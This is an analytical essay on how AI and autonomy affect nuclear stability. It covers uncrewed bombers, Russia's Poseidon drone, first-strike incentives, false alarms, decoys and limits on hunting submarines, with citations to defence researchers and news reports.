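The B-21 Raider is a new stealth bomber for nuclear and conventional weapons. The U.S. Air Force's fact sheet, *B-21 Raider*, describes it as "designed to accommodate manned or unmanned operations", but in July 2026 the Air Force confirmed that two pilots will fly it. *U.S. Air Force Confirms Two-Pilot Crew For B-21 Raider* (D'Urso, 2026) explains that the debate had been about whether a weapons and sensors officer should replace one of the pilots, not about removing the crew.

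Air Force leaders have long disliked the idea of an uncrewed nuclear bomber. In a 2013 report, the Air Force said that uncrewed aircraft might not be considered for nuclear strikes even if engineers developed the necessary safeguards (cited in Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, 2019). In 2016 General Robin Rand, who then commanded the bombers and ICBMs, said he liked "the man in the loop", particularly for nuclear missions.

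The main attraction of removing the crew is longer flights. Horowitz and colleagues put the longest B-2 bomber missions at 40 hours, while uncrewed aircraft have flown for 80. If each of 60 bombers needed 72 hours on the ground after every flight, 40-hour flights would keep about 21 in the air at any moment, safe from an attack on their bases, and 80-hour flights would keep about 32 there. The real gain would probably be smaller, because longer flights cause more wear and the bombers would depend on tanker aircraft for fuel.

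The United States kept nuclear-armed B-52s in the air during the 1960s but stopped in 1968, after crashes in Spain and Greenland scattered radioactive material. Those aircraft had crews, so having people on board does not prevent all accidents. But a crew can respond to a fire or a failed instrument that the designers of an autonomous aircraft's software did not foresee.

None of the main US nuclear programmes would remove the crew from a nuclear bomber:

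| Programme | Role | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| B-21 | Bomber with two pilots | In flight testing |
| Long-Range Standoff missile | New nuclear cruise missile | In development |
| Sentinel | New ICBM | In development, first missiles planned for the early 2030s |
| Valkyrie and X-62 | AI-piloted test aircraft | Experimental |

Air Force Global Strike Command says the B-21 refuelled in the air in April. *US Air Force B-21 Raider completes first weapons release test* (Singsit, 2026) reported in November that the aircraft had released a weapon for the first time. Congress has been cautious about the cost, and in January the House passed a defence package that cut some of the Air Force's nuclear spending, according to *Congress Trims USAF’s Nuclear Spending in ’26 Spending Package* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. The Air Force considers the new weapons urgent, and General Davis said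 in a 2026 statement to a Senate committee that there was "no remaining margin in our legacy forces".

### Poseidon

Russia has gone much further with Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone with a nuclear warhead. A submarine would launch it, and it would cross an ocean by itself to attack a coastal target. Nilsen (2026), in *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time*, writes that it is 24 metres long, with a reported range of 10,000 kilometres and a maximum depth of 1,000 metres. He describes it as a weapon for use after the first exchange of warheads. When President Vladimir Putin announced it in 2018, he called it a response to American missile defences, which cannot stop a weapon that travels underwater.

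The submarine Khabarovsk, the first of three built to carry Poseidon, can reportedly carry six. It first went to sea on 17 August 2026. Nilsen relied on Russian military blogs for that date, but the state news agency RIA Novosti (2026) confirmed later that month that the trials had begun. Construction started in 2014, and the navy had expected to receive the submarine in 2020. Russian experts told the newspaper Izvestia that they expect the navy to receive it within one or two years and the first Poseidons to be on duty by 2030, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng (2026).

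The weapon itself may be further from completion. In October 2025 Putin said that a submarine had launched a Poseidon and that its reactor had run "for a certain period of time", but gave no distance. No public evidence shows that one has crossed an ocean. Noviny.sk's *Rusko testuje ponorku Chabarovsk. Na palube má niesť šesť jadrových torpéd* (2026) reports that Western analysts think Russia is probably exaggerating what it can do.

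The drone's best protection is its speed. Izvestia's experts put its top speed at 110 to 130 kilometres an hour, and one of them, Dmitry Boltenkov, said that only certain torpedoes could catch it, and only with great luck. But at that speed it would be very loud. It would be much quieter at 10 kilometres an hour, though a 10,000-kilometre journey would then take about six weeks.

Little is known about its software. Horowitz and colleagues mention a Russian report that it might use AI to evade anti-submarine forces, but also cite the naval analyst H. I. Sutton, who expects it to follow a simple, fairly direct route. They found no evidence that it can choose its own target.

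They think Poseidon adds only marginally to Russia's ability to retaliate, because it cannot reach inland command centres, missile silos or cities. This seriously limits its use against military targets but matters less for deterrence, since New York and Los Angeles are on the coast and losing either would be a catastrophe. The stronger reason to call the gain marginal is that Russia already has far more ballistic missile warheads than American defences could stop.

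### Why a threatened state might remove the crew

Horowitz and colleagues argue that a country will accept more risk from autonomy if it fears that it could not otherwise retaliate. An uncrewed aircraft that stays up for days is less likely to be destroyed on the ground, and a drone that can evade the enemy's defences may seem more likely to reach its target. Uncrewed aircraft may also give a poorer country long range for less money, though a cheap aircraft is less likely to survive. A government that fears a coup might like a nuclear force that a few trusted people can control.

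The dangers are greatest for vehicles that go on patrol. A ballistic missile leaves its silo only after someone has decided to use it, while an uncrewed bomber might carry nuclear weapons for days before anyone decided to use them. During that time, control would depend on a communications link and the software on board. Losing a nuclear-armed drone would be far worse than the loss Horowitz and colleagues describe from 2011, when an American RQ-170 stealth drone came down in Iran and gave the Iranian government sensitive technology.

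The longer such aircraft fly, the more likely a failure becomes. Suppose ten are always in the air, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per day of escaping its operators' control. Over ten years, the chance of at least one such failure is about 97 percent. If the daily risk is one in a million, the chance falls to about 4 percent. But to be 95 percent confident that the risk is that low, testers would need about 3 million days of flying without a failure, or roughly 800 years with ten aircraft.

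Hacking is another danger, because nobody on board could disconnect a computer that an intruder had taken over. Cutting the communications link would make hacking harder, but it would also prevent the operators from recalling the vehicle, and an enemy could still plant malicious software during maintenance. In the worst case that Horowitz and colleagues describe, a third party takes control of one country's nuclear weapon and uses it to start a war between that country and another.

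Poseidon has a similar problem after launch. Horowitz and colleagues calculate that Poseidon, at its reported top speed, would take more than a day and a half to reach New York from the strait between Greenland and Iceland. If the two governments agreed to stop fighting during that time, Russia would have to send it a recall signal underwater, which could also give an enemy a way to interfere.

### The argument since 2019

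Supporters of Poseidon emphasise how hard it would be to find before launch. Boltenkov says it could lie motionless in the ocean and start moving when it receives a signal. Russia could then use it even if the submarine that carried it had been destroyed. But Russia would be leaving a nuclear weapon and a reactor unguarded on the seabed, where another navy might find them.

Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, gives more weight than the 2019 paper to the argument that uncrewed nuclear vehicles could make war less likely. A country with few nuclear weapons might feel more secure if such vehicles could keep some of them at sea or in the air for months, and so feel less pressure to strike first. But he thinks most countries will avoid these vehicles if they expect to lose control over them, though he calls Russia "admittedly a large caveat".

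Horowitz adds that people tend to overrate a new technology at first and may later trust it less than it deserves. An uncrewed nuclear vehicle would therefore be most dangerous in its early years, when its owner had little experience of its failures. He suggests an agreement on incidents involving autonomous military systems, modelled on the US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, so that governments could share information before an accident led to escalation.

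North Korea, which has a small arsenal and good reason to fear a disarming strike, offers some support for the 2019 prediction. In March 2023 it announced that it had spent more than 59 hours testing Haeil, an underwater drone meant to carry a nuclear warhead. South Korea's military thought the claims were probably exaggerated.

The United States has much less reason to take this risk while its submarines remain hidden. If an enemy learned to track them, bombers that could stay in the air for days would become more valuable, and the case for flying them without crews would be stronger.

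## Does fear of vulnerability raise the risk of war by itself?

A government acts on what it believes about its own forces and the enemy's, so if it wrongly believes an enemy can find its submarines, it may behave as dangerously as if the enemy really could.

Kallenborn argues that AI could be dangerous even if it helped an attacker locate enough nuclear forces at only one moment, perhaps with some luck. In a crisis, neither government would know whether such an opportunity existed, and each might take precautions that looked like preparations for an attack. Kallenborn imagines a Russian official asking whether the United States has moved its bombers because it fears a strike or because it is about to carry one out. He doesn't assume that a country would use the opportunity, since it might come in peacetime or when the attacker has too few weapons within range.

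Loss is more sceptical about the technology but has a similar worry. He thinks AI will improve counterforce only slightly, yet a "good enough" ability could tempt a leader who believes an enemy nuclear attack is imminent, because that leader would see striking first as the only alternative to being struck.

### When a partial strike becomes tempting

The earlier formula for a gamble on a first strike assumed that a country which doesn't attack will be safe. Without that assumption, striking first reduces the expected damage if:

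Chance that the enemy is about to attack > damage after striking first ÷ damage after being struck first

The table shows how sure a leader would have to be that the enemy will attack. The middle column assumes damage is proportional to the number of enemy weapons left. The last column assumes damage grows with the square root of that number, because the enemy would aim its first few weapons at the largest cities.

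| Enemy weapons destroyed by striking first | Certainty needed, proportional damage | Certainty needed, largest cities hit first |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 71% |
| 90% | 10% | 32% |
| 99% | 1% | 10% |

An attacker that can destroy 90 percent of its enemy's weapons is still far from being able to disarm that enemy, but it needs much less certainty to strike first than an attacker that can destroy half. The calculation ignores the moral and political cost of starting a nuclear war, and the chance that the crisis will end peacefully if everyone waits, so real leaders would probably need to be much surer. But each side can make the same calculation about the other, and a country that thinks its enemy is tempted to strike first has more reason to expect an attack. The economist Thomas Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

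### Misread precautions and false alarms

Suppose Russian officials think there is a 5 percent chance that the United States is planning an attack, and a 90 percent chance that it would disperse its bombers if it were. If they think there is only a 5 percent chance that it would disperse them otherwise, seeing the bombers move raises their estimate of an attack to 49 percent. If they instead think there is a 60 percent chance that it would disperse them out of fear alone, the estimate rises only to about 7 percent. Frequent exercises make dispersal less alarming because they make it more common when no attack is planned, although a country planning an attack could also disguise its preparations as an exercise.

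Fear can also make a leader more likely to believe a false alarm. A warning system might detect every real attack and have a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm in a given hour. If the chance of an attack in that hour is one in a million, an alarm has about a 1 percent chance of being real. A leader who puts the chance of attack at 1 in 100 would be about 99 percent sure that the same alarm was real. If that fear is unfounded and the chance is still one in a million, the alarm is almost certainly false. In 1983 a partly automated Soviet system wrongly reported an American missile attack, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, chose not to report it as real.

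AI can also produce false beliefs. During the war with Iran, a false report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). An analyst at US Special Operations Command had used a large language model to write it (Biddle, 2026, *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*). Biddle's title may overstate the danger, since China might only have protested if the ship had been intercepted. But US forces did prepare to intercept it, and officials found the error only shortly before the planned operation (Mehta, 2026, *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error*).

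That error arose in ordinary intelligence work, where the Pentagon is adopting AI fastest. In 2024 Paul Scharre and Michael Depp argued that AI in the nuclear chain of command brought both opportunities and risks. They review that argument in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026) and say that nuclear uses are "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis and office work. They see modest progress towards agreement on human control of nuclear weapons. Such agreements wouldn't prevent a person from launching nuclear weapons because of a false report.

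### What governments do when they doubt their own forces

In a June 2025 paper for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer examine how AI outside the nuclear forces could lead to nuclear war. They argue that a country which thinks its retaliatory forces are becoming vulnerable may feel pressure to use them first in a crisis, and may adopt riskier policies well before one. Each of the main responses has a cost:

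| Response | Protection | New danger |
|---|---|---|
| Larger or more varied arsenal | An attacker has more to find and destroy | Rivals enlarge their own |
| Higher alert | Forces can disperse or fire sooner | Looks like preparation for an attack |
| Launch on warning | Missiles leave before warheads land | A false alarm can start a war |
| Delegated launch authority | Officers can retaliate if leaders are dead or cut off | More people can start a nuclear war |
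| Attacks on satellites | The enemy loses sight of its targets | May look like the start of a first strike |

Some of these responses are already visible. Chernavskikh and Palayer think worry about advanced US conventional weapons, which they expect to become more autonomous, is probably one cause of China's nuclear build-up. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), also from SIPRI, quotes a retired Chinese missile officer who said China could retaliate before an enemy's weapons landed. It also cites a 2024 Lawrence Livermore laboratory report that used the threat of AI-assisted submarine hunting to argue for American road-mobile missiles.

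It is hard to tell how much of this is due to AI. Su and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has directly linked AI to the spread of launch on warning, and China and Russia have worried about American missile defences for decades. Those worries still support Loss's point about perception, because both countries are preparing for what the defences might become.

Loss expects the worst effects in a small nuclear state. North Korea might keep warheads mounted on its missiles, let officers launch them without a new order and plan to fire many at once, early in a war. If North Korea also built more missiles, the United States might improve its ability to destroy them, and China would see that as a threat to its own forces. SIPRI judges that large, varied arsenals will probably stay survivable in the near term, while smaller ones may not. The United States therefore has less reason than most nuclear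 states to fear for its own forces, but it could still face an enemy that fears losing its arsenal.

Bracken (2026), in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, expects the next 15 years to be "intrinsically more dangerous", whatever policies governments choose, partly because AI can combine many kinds of data to follow moving targets. He compares this to the phone apps that American car insurers use to track their customers' driving. The comparison suits missile trucks, whose crews may carry phones and use public roads, but it suits submarines badly because a submarine on patrol carries no device that constantly reports its position. In *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (FPRI, 2020), Bracken had already warned that countries would build more nuclear weapons to offset better tracking.

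### The Cold War as a test

Bracken writes that until recently nobody could reliably track such targets. Long and Green (2015) disagree in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, arguing that the United States became good at tracking Soviet missile submarines and mobile missiles during the Cold War, and that second-strike forces have been far more vulnerable than most analysts believe. A review published by ISSF, a forum for security scholars, goes too far when it concludes from their work that intelligence is no obstacle to a first strike. An attacker would still have had to destroy everything at once, including a very large force of Soviet missiles in silos.

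The United States did not attack the Soviet Union in the 1970s, even though Soviet forces were vulnerable. This is evidence against the idea that a country will strike whenever it gains an advantage. It is weaker evidence about whether fear of vulnerability leads to war, because Soviet leaders may not have known how exposed they were. *Shadowing Soviet subs during the cold war*, a blog post that appears to quote a book, says the American strategy depended on the Soviet Navy never realising how often US submarines followed its own. A blog is a weak source, but secrecy was certainly part of the method.

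*The Naval Intelligence Underpinnings of Reagan's Maritime Strategy* (Ford and Rosenberg, 2005) describes how the US Navy openly targeted Soviet missile submarines in the 1980s to put pressure on the Kremlin in a crisis. By then the Soviet Union was keeping many of these submarines in defended waters near home. Its leaders also had spies watch for signs of a coming nuclear attack, and Petrov's false alarm happened during this period. Fear of vulnerability coincided with more dangerous behaviour, but no war followed.

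One peaceful outcome can't rule out a substantial risk. If fear had created a 2 percent chance of nuclear war every year, the world would still have had a 45 percent chance of getting through 40 years without one.

Loss wrote in 2019 that no country had ever attacked another's operational nuclear arsenal. Ukraine has since hit Russian nuclear-capable bombers and early-warning radars, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons of its own, so Russia had little reason to think that a disarming strike was beginning. India and Pakistan both have nuclear weapons, and in May 2025 an Indian cruise missile hit an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said that the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the missile was nuclear, according to Su and colleagues. Pakistan did not respond with nuclear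 weapons, but a policy of launching on warning would have left it almost no time to decide against doing so.

### Decoys in a crisis

Decoys reduce the temptation to strike first. In the earlier example, 40 good decoys raised the average number of surviving submarines from 0.1 to 6.4 out of ten. If we count only submarines and assume proportional damage, a leader would have to be 64 percent sure of an enemy attack before striking first made sense, instead of 1 percent. The defender also no longer has to use its weapons early for fear of losing them.

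Sending the decoys to sea during the crisis could alarm the enemy. The United States has only 14 missile submarines, so an enemy that detected 50 would know that most were decoys and that the US Navy was preparing for something. A country planning to strike first would want to protect its remaining submarines just as much as a country afraid of being struck would. Keeping some decoys at sea all the time would make them less alarming but give the enemy longer to study them.

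Deception could also disrupt an enemy's warning systems. The United States wants an enemy to be unsure where American submarines are but certain that no American attack is under way, and Geist's fog of war could obscure both. Many sensors serve both nuclear and conventional forces, and false data planted in one network might reach another that warns of missile attacks. Kallenborn suggests disabling an enemy's sensors by electronic, cyber or space-based attack, but SIPRI warns that a country might treat a cyberattack on a satellite that serves both kinds of forces as an attack on its nuclear deterrent. Physical decoys are safer in this respect because they don't interfere with the enemy's equipment.

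Arms control is harder when countries hide how many missiles they have. A cautious American planner may assume that all of China's roughly 320 new silos hold missiles and ask for more warheads, so empty silos could encourage a build-up against missiles that don't exist.

Inspectors could check the total without learning where every missile is. Suppose China declared that 100 silos were loaded and inspectors opened 32 of its silos at random. They should find about 10 missiles if the declaration was true, and about 20 if China had loaded 200. China could then move missiles among the silos to restore the uncertainty. Submarine decoys are more awkward to inspect, because an inspector who examined one closely might learn how to recognise decoys at sea. But decoys carry no missiles, so a treaty could ignore them and count real submarines in port.

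### Proposed limits on tracking submarines

Su and colleagues recommend reducing undersea encounters, starting with rules of conduct, because missile submarines are so important to deterrence. They would model the rules on a 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, a 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities, which also covered interference with command networks, and a voluntary 2014 code for naval encounters in the western Pacific that the United States, China, Russia and France have joined. Such rules work best between ships and aircraft that can see each other, but submarines and underwater drones try to go unnoticed.

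Stronger limits could forbid countries from following each other's missile submarines, or set aside areas of ocean where nobody may hunt them. A ban on following would be difficult to enforce, because a navy that accused another of breaking it would have to reveal how it had detected the follower, and perhaps where its own submarine had been.

A protected area creates a different problem because a country that cheats would know where to look. In the earlier search example, the chance of finding a particular US missile submarine during its patrol would rise from 12 to 71 percent if the United States kept its submarines in a protected area a tenth the size of the original search area. Russia and China would lose less because most of their missile submarines already stay near home.

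Some equipment would be easier to limit. Satellites can photograph 40-metre drones in port. Other navies can hear powerful active sonar from far away, so they could verify a ban on using it across whole oceans. But attack submarines and seabed microphones have other uses that no navy would give up. Software is the hardest part to verify. Su and colleagues cite, as an example of potentially destabilising activity, a 2023 test in which Australia, Britain and the United States used AI to process sonar data for tracking Chinese submarines. Another country could run such a program on recordings it already had, with no outward sign.

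A change in launch policy would need less inspection. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, urges nuclear-armed countries to move away from plans for prompt retaliation, which would reduce the danger from false alarms. The United States could do this alone while its submarines remain hidden, but it would have to accept losing more silo-based missiles in an attack. Kimball also calls for regular reports on AI in nuclear operations and independent audits. He wrote in September that the Trump administration had failed to engage constructively with Russia or China on nuclear weapons since New START expired. If the three governments negotiate rules for the sea, the United States will have to decide whether to accept limits on hunting other countries' submarines in order to protect its own.
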